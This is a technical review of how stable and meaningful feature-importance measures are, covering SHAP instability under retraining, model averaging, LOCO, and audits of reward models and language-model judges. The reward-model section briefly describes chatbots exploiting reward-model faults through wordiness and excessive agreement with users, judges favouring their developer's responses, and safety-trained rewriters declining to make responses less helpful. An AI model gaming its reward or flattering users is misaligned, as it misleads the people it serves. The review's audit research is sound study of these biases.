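An auditor who asks what drives a prediction usually has one trained model. Training it again with a different random seed or a slightly different sample of cases would produce another model that is just as accurate. If the two models rank the features differently, the answer depends on whether the question is about one of them or about all models that predict equally well. An applicant rejected by the first model needs an explanation of that model, while a scientist using the model to study a disease has no reason to prefer one seed to another.

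Two identical features show how far equally good models can differ. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ both equal the same quantity $U$, with variance 1, and take the models

$$f_w(X) = w X_1 + (1-w) X_2$$

The prediction is $U$ for every $w$, so each feature always has a correlation of 1 with the predictions. The interventional attributions have standard deviations $|w|$ for $X_1$ and $|1-w|$ for $X_2$. All the attribution goes to $X_1$ when $w = 1$ and to $X_2$ when $w = 0$. When $w = 3$, the standard deviations are 3 and 2.

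### How much a correlation can change

Retrained models rarely make identical predictions, but correlations change little when the predictions do. Let $f$ and $g$ be two models. The covariances of feature $j$ with them differ by its covariance with $f - g$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a covariance never exceeds the product of the two standard deviations. Therefore

$$|\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, f) - \mathrm{Cov}(X_j, g)| = |\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, f - g)| \le \sigma_{X_j}\,\sqrt{E[(f-g)^2]}$$

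The square root is the root-mean-square gap between the models, written $\varepsilon$. Dividing by $\sigma_{X_j}$ shows that $\sigma_f r_j$ changes by at most $\varepsilon$. Within one model, $\sigma_f$ is the same for every feature, so $\sigma_f r_j$ ranks the features in the same order as correlation does. Two features can swap places only if their values of $\sigma_f |r_j|$ in the first model differ by at most $2\varepsilon$.

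High accuracy keeps $\varepsilon$ small. Under squared error, a model's excess error over the ideal predictor equals its mean squared distance from that predictor. Two models that each have an excess error of at most 0.01 are therefore at most 0.2 apart in root-mean-square distance. Equal accuracy alone does not keep $\varepsilon$ small, because two poor models can have the same error and make quite different predictions.

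Interventional attributions have no such bound. In the family $f_w$ the gap is zero, yet the attributions can take any size.

A ranking can be stable under retraining and still be wrong, though. An alphabetical ranking, for instance, would never change. In the four-feature example, correlation ranks $X_4$ first for every accurate model, including the one that doesn't use it, so the ranking is stable but doesn't show which features a model uses.

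### Faithful, stable and complete

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once if the models have the Rashomon property. This property means that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, one model gives $j$ the higher importance score and another gives $k$ the higher score. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever the model scores $j$ higher. It is stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it orders every pair of features. (This is unrelated to the completeness of attributions that add up to a prediction.)

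Suppose a ranking were complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it places one of the two features first, say $j$. Because it is stable, it places $j$ first for every model. But one model scores $k$ higher, so a faithful ranking must place $k$ first for that model, which is a contradiction.

The theorem applies to any importance score and compares several models, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what one model's attributions can reveal. It follows almost directly from the assumption that the models disagree, since a single list cannot match two models that disagree. The practical question is when accurate models disagree, and Caraker and colleagues show that they must if swapping two features leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. Swapping the same two inputs in any model then gives an equally accurate model with the two scores exchanged. This condition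 requires the features to be equally useful as well as correlated, so the paper's subtitle, which claims the result for collinearity in general, is too broad.

The theorem also doesn't distinguish small reversals from large ones. Suppose the two features in $f_w$ correlate at 0.98 instead of being identical, and retraining moves $w$ from 1 to 0. The spreads of the attributions change from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, while the correlations with the predictions change from 1 and 0.98 to 0.98 and 1. Both rankings flip, so the theorem applies to correlation too, but only the change in the attributions would alter anyone's view of the model.

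### How often rankings flip

Most of the evidence comes from gradient boosting, which builds a predictor by adding decision trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models with XGBoost, an implementation of this method, on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei. Two measurements of nuclear size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", correlate at 0.98, and SHAP ranked them in opposite orders in 48% of model pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair of measurements correlates at 0.82 but differs in importance, and its order changed only 2% of the time. Some of this instability comes from the test data, which also varied with the random seed. When the team fixed the test set, the share of measurement pairs with unstable rankings fell from 37% to 23%.

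They also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 XGBoost models on each. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. One unstable pair of minor features was enough to count, so the survey didn't measure how often the most important feature changes, although the paper's introduction presents the 68% that way. Datasets with many features also have more pairs that could qualify, which helps explain why the rate rose from 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features to 93% for the rest. But 20 models can miss an unstable pair, so Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a lower bound.

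American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. To simulate loan decisions, the team generated 10,000 applications with five income features, such as salary and bonus, that correlated at 0.7, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants denied, the top reason would have depended on which model the lender used.

### First-mover bias in boosted trees

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, propose a mechanism for this instability:

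1. Two correlated features, A and B, offer almost the same improvement, so a small accident decides which one the first tree uses. Suppose it is A.
2. The tree removes part of A's signal from the errors that the next tree must predict. Because B overlaps with A, B also becomes less useful.
3. A keeps a slight advantage in the errors that remain, so later trees tend to choose it again.
4. The advantage accumulates over hundreds of trees, and SHAP gives most of the credit to A. With another seed, it might have gone to B.

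The third step is the doubtful one. The paper supports it with an example in which the target is A plus noise and each round of boosting fits a straight line to one feature. After a first round on A, the gain from choosing A again is $1/\rho^2$ times the gain from choosing B, or 1.23 times when the features correlate at 0.9. But the ratio was already $1/\rho^2$ before the first round, because only A affects the target. The example therefore shows that the better feature has the larger gain whether or not it was chosen first.

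If both features matter equally, the same arithmetic favours the latecomer. Let the target be $(A+B)/2$ plus noise, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate, the fraction of each fitted step that the model keeps. After a first step on A, the remaining errors have these covariances with the features:

$$\text{with } A:\ \tfrac12(1+\rho)(1-\eta) \qquad\qquad \text{with } B:\ \tfrac12(1+\rho)(1-\eta\rho)$$

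The second is larger, so the next step uses B. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that simple linear boosting alternates this way. They attribute the bias in real boosted trees to threshold splits, multi-level trees, and the common practice of giving each tree only a random subset of features.

Their experiments support the mechanism better than the algebra does. In a group of five equally important features, the top-ranked feature's share of the group's importance grew steadily as they added trees to one model, but stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees among independent models and averaged the attributions. A single model with about 15,000 trees also had the least stable rankings of the four main methods at every level of correlation. However, its rankings were less stable than an ordinary tuned model's even with uncorrelated features (0.955 against 0.972, where 1 means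 identical rankings in every run), and its predictions were worse. Fitting noise therefore probably explains much of its instability.

*The Attribution Impossibility* also predicts the size of the bias. It assumes that, in a model with $T$ trees, the first feature accounts for $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits and its correlated partner for $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$. If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the ratio of the two scores is

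$$\frac{\phi_{\text{first}}}{\phi_{\text{other}}} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

This predicted ratio is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. At 0.9, Caraker and colleagues measured split ratios of only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. For trees with a single split, they correct the prediction by multiplying $\rho^2$ by about 0.64, the share of a normal variable's variance that one split can capture. The corrected ratio is 2.1, close to the measured 2.0. A proof checked in Lean shows that the original ratio follows from the assumed split counts, but the measurements show that real boosted trees don't have those counts.

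### Averaging attributions over many models

If each model chooses arbitrarily between correlated features, averaging over many models should cancel out those choices. Caraker and colleagues designed DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) to do this. It trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings and lets each tree use only 10% to 50% of the features. It keeps the models that predict almost as well as the best one, selects up to 30 that rely on different features, and averages their SHAP values. They compared DASH with a simpler method that averages 30 models with the same settings but different seeds. The table shows the average rank correlation between the importance rankings from 50 repeated runs.

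| Data | One tuned model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Most of the gain comes from averaging independent models, however they were chosen. DASH's selection step adds to that gain on the breast cancer data, but on the superconductor data a plain average of the most accurate models scored higher than DASH, at 0.976.

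When two features are nearly tied, ranking them consistently can require averaging attributions over many models. With averages over 10 models, the order of worst perimeter and worst area still flipped 45% of the time, and with averages over 25 models it flipped 30% of the time. The reported rate fell to zero at 50 models, but the team had trained only 50, so every average of 50 probably used the same models.

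Averaging importance across models also gives credit to any feature that some of the models use. In a simulation where one feature determined the target and a second only correlated with it at 0.9, DASH gave the second feature 8.9% of total importance, compared with 6.8% for a single tuned model. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH's figure rose to 17.3%. The averaged figures describe the collection of models fairly but are a worse guide to what determines the target.

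### Averaging the models first

The alternative is to average the models' predictions and explain the resulting ensemble. For signed Shapley values, this gives the same result as averaging the models' attributions, provided that all the calculations use the same reference data. The results match because the ensemble's value function is the average of its members' value functions, and the Shapley formula is linear.

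Averaging attributions across models before taking absolute values can give a different result from averaging the absolute values. For example, the models $3X_1 - 2X_2$ and $-2X_1 + 3X_2$, with identical features of unit spread, average to $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$, so each feature's attributions have a spread of 0.5. Averaging the two models' separate spreads gives 2.5 instead. One of the two papers on DASH averages signed values first, while the other averages absolute values.

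Measures based on prediction error are not linear in the model, and for these the choice matters more. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, analyse LOCO. Let $\mathcal{E}$ and $\mathcal{E}_{-j}$ be the amounts by which the errors of the full model and the one retrained without feature $j$ exceed the lowest possible errors for their features. With $n$ cases,

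$$\widehat{\mathrm{LOCO}}_j - \mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathcal{E}_{-j} - \mathcal{E} + O(n^{-1/2})$$

Averaging the predictions of many models reduces these excess errors, but averaging their LOCO scores doesn't. If the outputs of $B$ models correlate at $c$, averaging their predictions multiplies the part of the excess error that comes from variation between models by $c + (1-c)/B$, which is 0.55 for ten models that correlate at 0.5. Paillard and colleagues conclude that the error in LOCO shrinks by the same factor. Their conclusion holds only if the full and reduced models are equally biased, which they take for granted in their proof.

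Their experiments nonetheless favour averaging the models rather than their scores. On three simulated problems with 20 features and 512 cases, LOCO scores from an ensemble of neural networks were closer to the true values than the averaged scores of individual networks, and better separated relevant features from irrelevant ones. SAGE also improved. Conditional and ordinary permutation importance changed little because a model's excess error cancels when the same model is evaluated on both original and altered inputs.

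The team then predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. An ensemble of ten models explained 62% of the variance, while its average member explained 54%. LOCO on the ensemble identified two proteins with known links to insulin and fat mass, but their averaged scores were hard to distinguish from zero. The known links make the ensemble result credible, though nobody knows the correct importance of all the proteins.

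Neither remedy explains a single deployed model. If a bank rejects an applicant using one model, attributions averaged over 30 others may highlight a feature that played no part in the decision. The bank could instead deploy the ensemble, whose attributions would describe the actual decision and be more stable. Otherwise, the average can only show which parts of the single model's ranking would probably change after retraining.

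### How demanding a stability test is

Correlation alone doesn't make rankings unstable. In a dataset of 32,581 LendingClub loans, Caraker and colleagues tested the three pairs of features with correlations of about 0.5 or more, out of 231 possible pairs, and found none unstable. Age and length of credit history correlate at 0.86, but age has three times the importance, so retraining doesn't reverse them. The two features in each tested pair differed widely in importance, and the average gap was more than 36 times its standard error. We can infer little about the rest of the ranking from these three pairs.

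A high overall rank correlation can also hide changes among the top-ranked features. In the simulated data behind the table above, 50 features had effects ranging from large to zero, so any reasonable model would put most of them in roughly the right order. The single tuned model had an overall rank correlation of 0.958, but the overlap between its top five features in different runs was only about 0.55. Random forests, which average independently grown trees, had an overall correlation of 0.978 and a top-five overlap of 0.375.

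Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, show that whether attributions appear stable depends strongly on the test. They use "explanation multiplicity" for cases in which repeated runs of one method explain the same prediction differently. Retraining can cause this, and so can SHAP's own sampling, because common versions fill in unknown features from a random set of rows (100 in this study). Retraining generally caused more disagreement than sampling on datasets with fewer than 1,000 people, while sampling caused more on datasets with about 45,000.

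They compared runs by the distance between their lists of attributions and by the overlap between their top three features. Almost no pair of runs exceeded the distance threshold. That threshold was the typical distance between random divisions of a fixed amount of importance, so staying below it showed only that the explanations varied less than random ones. On one credit dataset, between 10% and 65% of comparisons exceeded the threshold for the top three, depending on the model and sampling method. With one neural network on that dataset, even the leading feature differed in 43% of comparisons. With the same network on two smaller datasets, the leading feature stayed the same in about 96% of runs.

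Replacing the random rows with a few cluster averages made the runs agree much better. But the top three features on the same credit dataset differed from those obtained with the full training data in 78% to 90% of comparisons, by the same threshold. Hwang and colleagues point out that the cluster averages define a different value function, so the runs agree on attributions for a slightly different quantity.

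### Recovering a known order

A stable ranking can also be wrong. Cickovic and Serafino tested rankings against a known order in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views. They generated datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features in which the target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted model and a neural network, then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. They repeated this 500 times and compared each ranking with the order of the true weights, reporting the rank correlation for the top ten features.

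The rankings recovered the known order almost perfectly when the features were independent. With mildly correlated features (median absolute correlation about 0.20), the median rank correlation with that order typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. In many runs, one of the three features with the largest weights dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

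If a linear model has learned the right weights and its features have equal variances, interventional SHAP recovers the true order however correlated the features are, so the Shapley formula alone can't explain the loss. The errors must come from the fitted weights, from unequal variances, or from models such as forests that spread their splits over correlated features. The post doesn't separate these causes.

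It also doesn't test marginal correlations, which would probably have done worse. If the pairwise correlations are roughly normally distributed around zero, a median absolute value of 0.20 implies a standard deviation of about 0.30. If the weights are also unrelated in size and sign, the other 49 features together typically contribute about $\sqrt{49} \times 0.30 \approx 2.1$ times as much to a feature's correlation as the feature itself does, so each correlation would mostly reflect the other features.

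A small example shows that averaging over runs doesn't fix this kind of error. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) trained random forests on five features of variance 1, with the target $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise. The two useful features had a correlation of 0.5, and every other pair had a correlation of 0.8. The forest's built-in importance score, which adds up how much the splits on each feature reduce prediction error, ranked all three useless features above both useful ones, even when averaged over 1,000 runs.

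This follows from the covariance identity. $X_1$ has a covariance of $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ with the signal $X_1 + X_2$, while a useless feature has $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$. Each useless feature is therefore the better single predictor, and a tree that chooses one feature at a time tends to select it. Ranking by marginal correlation produces the same error. When all the pairs correlated at 0.8, the useful features had a covariance of 1.8, and the forest ranked them first. Fröhlich and colleagues reduce the error by reweighting the cases at each split so that the candidate feature is uncorrelated with the others, although strong reweighting loses some predictive accuracy.

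Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting importance for groups of related features instead. This avoids the impossibility theorem because it doesn't rank features within a group, and it can also remove the arbitrariness. For example, in the family $f_w$, the signed attributions of the two copies add up to $U$ for every $w$. Grouping also helps with suppressors. In the four-feature example, grouping $X_1$ with $X_2$ leaves only the signal $S$. The attributions cancel only if the signed values are added before taking absolute values. Choosing the groups is harder, and Cickovic and Serafino warn that with many correlated features it can become a research task in its own right.

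## Reward models and language-model judges

The features in those simulations were columns of numbers, so an analyst could change one and rerun the model. Many predictors now score text, which has no column for length or tone. A reward model, for example, takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses from which a person has chosen one. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, training fits the scores so that

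$$P(\text{person chooses } y^+ \text{ over } y^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,\,y^+) - r(x,\,y^-)]}}$$

Developers train a chatbot to write responses that a reward model scores highly. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that developers ask to pick the better of two responses, as a cheap substitute for human raters.

A chatbot trained on a faulty reward model learns to exploit the model's faults. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) lists common complaints about chatbots that may result from this, including wordiness, excessive formatting and too much agreement with the user. Auditors want to know whether length, tone or flattery drives the score. Helpful responses tend to be longer, so a reward model that rewarded only helpfulness would still score long responses higher on average. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses therefore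 can't show whether length itself drives the score.

### Rewriting a text twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, ask GPT-4o to make a response longer or shorter without changing anything else, then compare the scores. Each version is a complete, readable text, so the method mostly avoids off-manifold inputs.

When GPT-4o rewrites a response to change its length, it alters other things too. In one example, the reward model ArmoRM gave a short, untidy list of the advantages of solid-state drives a score of 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.174, but its formatting was also tidier. When GPT-4o was asked to shorten that version again, the result scored 0.163. The estimated effect of length is 0.040 points when the longer version is compared with the original, but only 0.010 when it is compared with the shortened version, which is also tidy.

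To see when this works, write $w$ for the attribute (1 for long, 0 for short), $z$ for everything the rewriter preserves, such as the topic, and $\xi$ for everything it may alter, such as formatting. Reber and colleagues assume that the score is a sum, $u(w, z) + v(\xi)$. For a text that starts out short, the two comparisons give

$$\text{one rewrite:}\quad u(1,z) - u(0,z) + v(\xi') - v(\xi)$$

$$\text{two rewrites:}\quad u(1,z) - u(0,z) + v(\xi') - v(\xi'')$$

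Here $\xi$ is the original style, and $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ are the styles after the first and second rewrites. If both rewrites draw their style from the same distribution, the last two terms in the second line cancel on average. The last two terms in the first line don't, because the original author's style differs from GPT-4o's.

The paper lists ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations. Four of the answers were originally short and four were originally long, which is enough to work through the calculation.

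| Estimate of the effect of length | Short originals | Long originals | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long originals minus short originals | – | – | 0.014 |
| One rewrite | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| Two rewrites | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

Eight texts are far too few to measure ArmoRM's bias, but they show how much the estimate depends on the choice of comparison. On the full ELI5 data, using one rewrite or two also gave substantially different estimates.

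The second rewrite cancels only side effects that occur in both directions. In one example about tone, GPT-4o made a response more negative by changing "is able to" to "is unable to" in a claim about what a criminal justice degree prepares students for. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the original claim. The method counts this as an effect of tone, although ArmoRM may have penalised the false statement. This example accounts for about a third of the total effect across the ten examples printed for tone.

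### How much of the length effect survives

Reber and colleagues applied both methods to three leading reward models and plotted the effects in standardised units. Comparing groups gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than rewriting did, but smaller effects of sentiment. For a model called FsfairX, they conclude that earlier reports may have exaggerated its length bias. Another team had built a second model, OffsetBias, to remove several of FsfairX's suspected biases. The rewriting results indicate that OffsetBias lost the remaining preference for length but began to penalise complexity.

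A group comparison is a marginal correlation on a different scale, so these results show that marginal correlations can poorly predict what happens when someone changes a real input. The error can go in either direction, as it did for parenthood and gender in Rotterdam. The larger effect for sentiment is less certain than the smaller one for length, because changing a text's tone can also change its claims.

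A test on film reviews supports the result for length. The team used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, on the assumption that length barely affects its scores. They then selected about 9,000 reviews in different proportions, from a sample in which half of both the positive and the negative reviews were long to one in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. If sentiment changes the score by $g$ and length has no effect, the gap between long and short reviews is

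$$g \times \bigl[P(\text{long} \mid \text{positive}) - P(\text{long} \mid \text{negative})\bigr]$$

This is zero in the first sample, half of $g$ when the shares are 75% and 25%, and all of $g$ in the last. As expected, the group comparison's estimate of the effect of length became large as the correlation grew, while the rewriting estimate stayed close to zero.

A method that always returned zero would also have passed this test, so the team repeated it with helpfulness, which should raise ArmoRM's scores. As they made helpful responses more likely to be complex, the estimate from comparing groups increased, while the estimate from rewriting stayed nearly constant. This shows that the rewriting estimate resists confounding by complexity, but the test can't confirm its size because nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM.

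The effect estimated from rewrites also depends on how much GPT-4o changes the length, because Reber and colleagues classify each text only as long or short. If long and short texts in the data differ by 200 words but the rewritten pairs differ by 50, a model that rewards every extra word equally will show an effect one quarter as large after rewriting. An auditor could check for this by dividing each estimate by the corresponding difference in word count.

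Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost only about $60. The method needs supervision, though, because GPT-4o sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it, and language models trained for safety tend not to comply when asked to make a response less helpful. The rewriter also wasn't given the prompt, which matters little when changing length but could matter when changing helpfulness.

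### Attribution through a surrogate model

Group comparisons and rewriting both use the reward model's own scores. SHAP can't use them directly for an attribute such as length, because it would have to combine the length of one text with the other attributes of different texts, and the reward model accepts only whole texts. Researchers who want SHAP values for attributes therefore measure the attributes of each text, fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, that predicts the score from them, and apply SHAP to the surrogate.

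The surrogate that minimizes squared error is $g(A) = E[r \mid A]$, where $A$ is the list of attributes. Each attribute has the same covariance with $g$ as with the real score $r$, by the argument that earlier linked correlations with predictions to correlations with the target. Using this ideal surrogate therefore doesn't change the correlation ranking. However, the SHAP values describe $g$, and they depend on which attributes the researcher included.

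Suppose a reward model's score is $2F$, where $F$ measures formatting, and length $L$ has no effect. Both attributes are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. A surrogate that receives only length learns $1.2L$ and explains 36% of the variance in the scores. SHAP then gives length attributions with a standard deviation of 1.2, although padding a response without changing its formatting would not change its score. If the surrogate also receives formatting, the attribution of length falls to zero. When a surrogate omits an attribute that the reward model uses, SHAP can therefore credit an attribute that has no effect, just as a correlation can, even if the analyst computes interventional values.

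A good fit reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because two surrogates can make the same prediction for every real text and still divide the credit differently among features.

Verhoeven and colleagues studied which preferences reward models learn. They trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different parts of PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,400 people rated responses from 21 chatbots. Each pair of responses was used to train 20 copies and withheld from the other five. They then trained a surrogate, a small neural network, to predict from differences between the two responses how likely the reward models were to prefer the one the person had chosen. For pairs that the reward models hadn't seen, the surrogate explained 52% of the variance. On a second dataset, it explained only 38%.

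On unseen PRISM pairs, the identity of the chatbot that wrote each response had the largest SHAP values of any attribute. The reward models never receive this information. They can only respond to the style and content that distinguish one chatbot from another, so changing the chatbot's name in the records would leave every reward score the same. The Dummy axiom does not force this attribution to zero, because it applies to the surrogate, which does use the name.

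### Looking for a direct conflict

None of these studies reports both a marginal correlation with the reward scores and a SHAP value for the same attribute, so they contain no direct example of a conflict in rank or sign. The closest comparison comes from Verhoeven and colleagues, who put related attributes into groups. For each group they report the average absolute SHAP value, after adding the signed values within the group, and the share of variance that the group explains alone. These are some of the results for unseen PRISM pairs:

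| Group of attributes | Average absolute SHAP value | Variance explained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot identity | 0.44 | 12% |
| Complexity, including length | 0.36 | 0% |
| Behaviours such as complying or refusing | 0.25 | 0% |
| Emotion | 0.14 | 0% |
| Type of reply, such as an opinion or apology | 0.13 | 24% |
| How strongly the person preferred the chosen response | 0.11 | 30% |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 8% |

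Complexity ranks second of the twelve groups by SHAP but ties for last when each group is used alone. The strength of the person's preference ranks sixth by SHAP but first when used alone. The rank correlation between the two rankings is about 0.1 across the twelve groups.

This is weaker evidence of the disagreement in the four-feature example than it seems. Complexity could explain nothing alone and still have large attributions only if its association with the outcome cancelled almost exactly against those of other attributes. The same would have to be true of behaviours and emotion. Three such coincidences are unlikely, so some of the zeros may be due to single-group models that fitted poorly.

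The paper also lists the correlation between each attribute and its own SHAP values, which readers could easily mistake for a marginal correlation. In a linear surrogate with interventional values, this correlation is always +1 or −1, however small the weight. It indicates the direction of an attribute's effect in the surrogate but almost nothing about its strength.

The audit's results point to length more than sycophancy, which contributed little overall. The SHAP value of complexity was more than twice as large for unseen pairs (0.36) as for pairs in the training data (0.15). Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models default to preferring longer, more complex responses on unfamiliar pairs and have to memorise the exceptions. They acknowledge that these are associations. They didn't rewrite any responses, so their findings neither confirm nor contradict the smaller length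 effects that Reber and colleagues measured.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* also comes close to comparing correlations with attributions. It defines a correlation between each attribute and the reward score, but the figures it gives for sentiment (0.017) and politeness (−0.007) are correlations with the human choice. Its SHAP values measure what individual words contribute to the score of a particular response, not their effect in general. For example, "alcohol" contributed +0.72 to the score of a response that suggested breathing exercises in place of drinking, and +0.14 to one that welcomed the user's drinking.

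The word scores also depend on how the software groups the text. "Deep" and "breaths" received exactly the same score, as did "using" and "mindfulness". The words in each pair are adjacent in the response, which suggests that the software hid each pair as a unit and divided the credit equally between the two words.

The study's clearest evidence of a conflict comes from adding attributes to a reward model that already takes the text as input. With text alone, the model distinguished chosen from rejected responses with an AUROC of 0.74.

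| Attribute added | Difference between chosen and rejected responses | AUROC after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the prompt | Almost none | 0.79 |
| Length | 16 characters longer on average | 0.77 |
| Refusal | Almost none (72–73% of both) | 0.76 |

Screening attributes one at a time would have discarded similarity, yet it improved the model more than length did. The paper attributes such gains to interactions, but similarity may instead work as a suppressor. Either way, all three attributes can be computed from the prompt and response, so the gains show what the text-only model had failed to extract rather than how much each attribute moves the final score.

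### How much a readable surrogate misses

A surrogate is useful to an auditor only if people can understand its inputs, and this restriction can make it much less accurate. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, measured this loss of accuracy with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges. They collected each judge's choices on 27,734 pairs of responses and tried several ways of reducing the differences between responses to 32 numerical features. They then had a language model describe each feature and checked the descriptions on new pairs.

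Of the 32 features produced by the most readable method, 18 had reliable descriptions, such as whether a response fulfils or refuses a sensitive request. A logistic regression on all 32 predicted the judges' choices with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.66. Features taken from a neural network trained to predict the choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of them had reliable descriptions. Much of what determines a judge's choice can therefore be predicted from the texts but is missing from the readable surrogate, and SHAP values for that surrogate would divide up only the part it captures.

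Measuring the attributes introduces another source of error. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied human choices between step-by-step answers to mathematical and logical questions. They scored every answer on 12 attributes, fitted boosted trees to predict the choices, and applied SHAP to the trees. They preferred SHAP to correlation because SHAP can capture interactions. To check the scoring, they repeated the analysis with attribute scores from three language models and from human annotators.

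Correctness, plausibility and completeness were usually among the strongest attributes, but whether conciseness helped or hurt an answer depended on the scorer. On questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, conciseness made an answer more likely to win according to OLMo's scores and less likely according to Gemini's. On another set of questions, Gemini's scores agreed with OLMo's, and GPT-4o's showed the opposite effect. The answers and human choices were the same within each set, so an auditor who used only one scorer could report that people like short answers or that they dislike them, depending on the scorer.

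Rewriting can also help separate such explanations for judges. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. GPT-5.1 may favour text resembling its own, or it may favour the way OpenAI's models handle harmful requests. The researchers think the second explanation probably accounts for some of the gap. An auditor could apply Reber and colleagues' method to a judge by showing it the two rewritten versions of a response side by side. The auditor could change how the response handles a harmful request, keep its style, and see whether the judge's choice changes. The auditor would also have to swap the order of the two versions, because judges tend to favour a response for its position.

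## Which measure answers which question

The right measure depends on the purpose. An auditor can learn what changes a judge's choice by showing the judge two rewritten versions of a response. A company that wants to know which responses its customers like needs the association between the responses' attributes and the customers' own choices, which the rewriting test can't measure.

Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has several biomarkers and a model that predicts a disease from them. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease, whether one test is still necessary when all the others are available, or whether a group of tests could replace it. A doctor who wants to treat the disease needs different evidence, because treating a symptom doesn't remove the disease. Auditors also ask about the model itself.

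| Question | Measure | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| What would change this model's output? | Rerun the model with the input changed; interventional Shapley values to divide the credit | The model's outputs for the altered inputs are meaningful |
| What is associated with the outcome? | Correlation or another one-feature test, on the real outcomes | The test can detect the shape of the relationship |
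| What adds information beyond the other features? | Conditional permutation importance or LOCO | The redrawn values follow the right distribution; for LOCO, both models are close to ideal |
| Does the model lean on a hidden proxy? | Correlation of the sensitive feature with the predictions, then a comparison of attributions between groups | The auditor has records of the sensitive feature |
| What should we change in the world? | An experiment, or a causal estimate such as do-Shapley values | Random assignment, or a correct causal graph with every common cause measured |

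Finding which features are associated with the target doesn't require a model. Ewald and colleagues consider direct tests of independence particularly suitable for this question. They also allow permutation importance if the feature is independent of the other features once the target is known, but they call such assumptions typically unrealistic. In the four-feature example, the condition fails because $X_1$ and $X_2$ share the disturbance whatever the target is. As a result, $X_2$ has a permutation importance of 8 even though it has no association with the target.

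Later work classifies permutation importance differently. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object to the guide's grouping of methods by how they remove a feature, because shuffling a feature and redrawing it given the others both count as perturbation but can produce different rankings. They recommend defining the quantity of interest before choosing an estimator. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, keep the guide's grouping but describe permutation importance as the effect of breaking a feature's links to everything else while the model stays fixed. On that description, it belongs with the question about the model's behaviour, except that it measures changes in error rather than output.

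Burk and colleagues also distinguish three things an importance score can describe: one fitted model, the training procedure that produced it, and the real relationship between the features and the target. One test set is enough to describe the fitted model. Describing the training procedure requires retraining the model repeatedly, and describing the real relationship requires a model close to the ideal predictor.

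Conditional permutation importance has an advantage over LOCO for testing whether a feature adds information, because it is doubly robust. If the analyst redraws the feature correctly and allows for chance, a score above zero shows that the feature adds information, even when the model is far from ideal. LOCO has no such guarantee when the model is imperfect. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest on 731 days of bike rentals and found that permutation importance and LOCO ranked features such as temperature, season and humidity differently. They conclude that LOCO's leading features all add information. The forest explained 90% of the variance in test data, but it may still be too imperfect to support that conclusion, because errors in the retrained forests also affect LOCO scores.

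An auditor looking for a hidden proxy can combine correlation with attribution. Let $A$ be a sensitive yes/no feature that the model doesn't receive. Shapley values add up to the prediction minus its average, so the gap between the groups' average predictions splits exactly among the inputs:

$$E[f(X) \mid A=1] - E[f(X) \mid A=0] = \sum_i \bigl(E[\phi_i \mid A=1] - E[\phi_i \mid A=0]\bigr)$$

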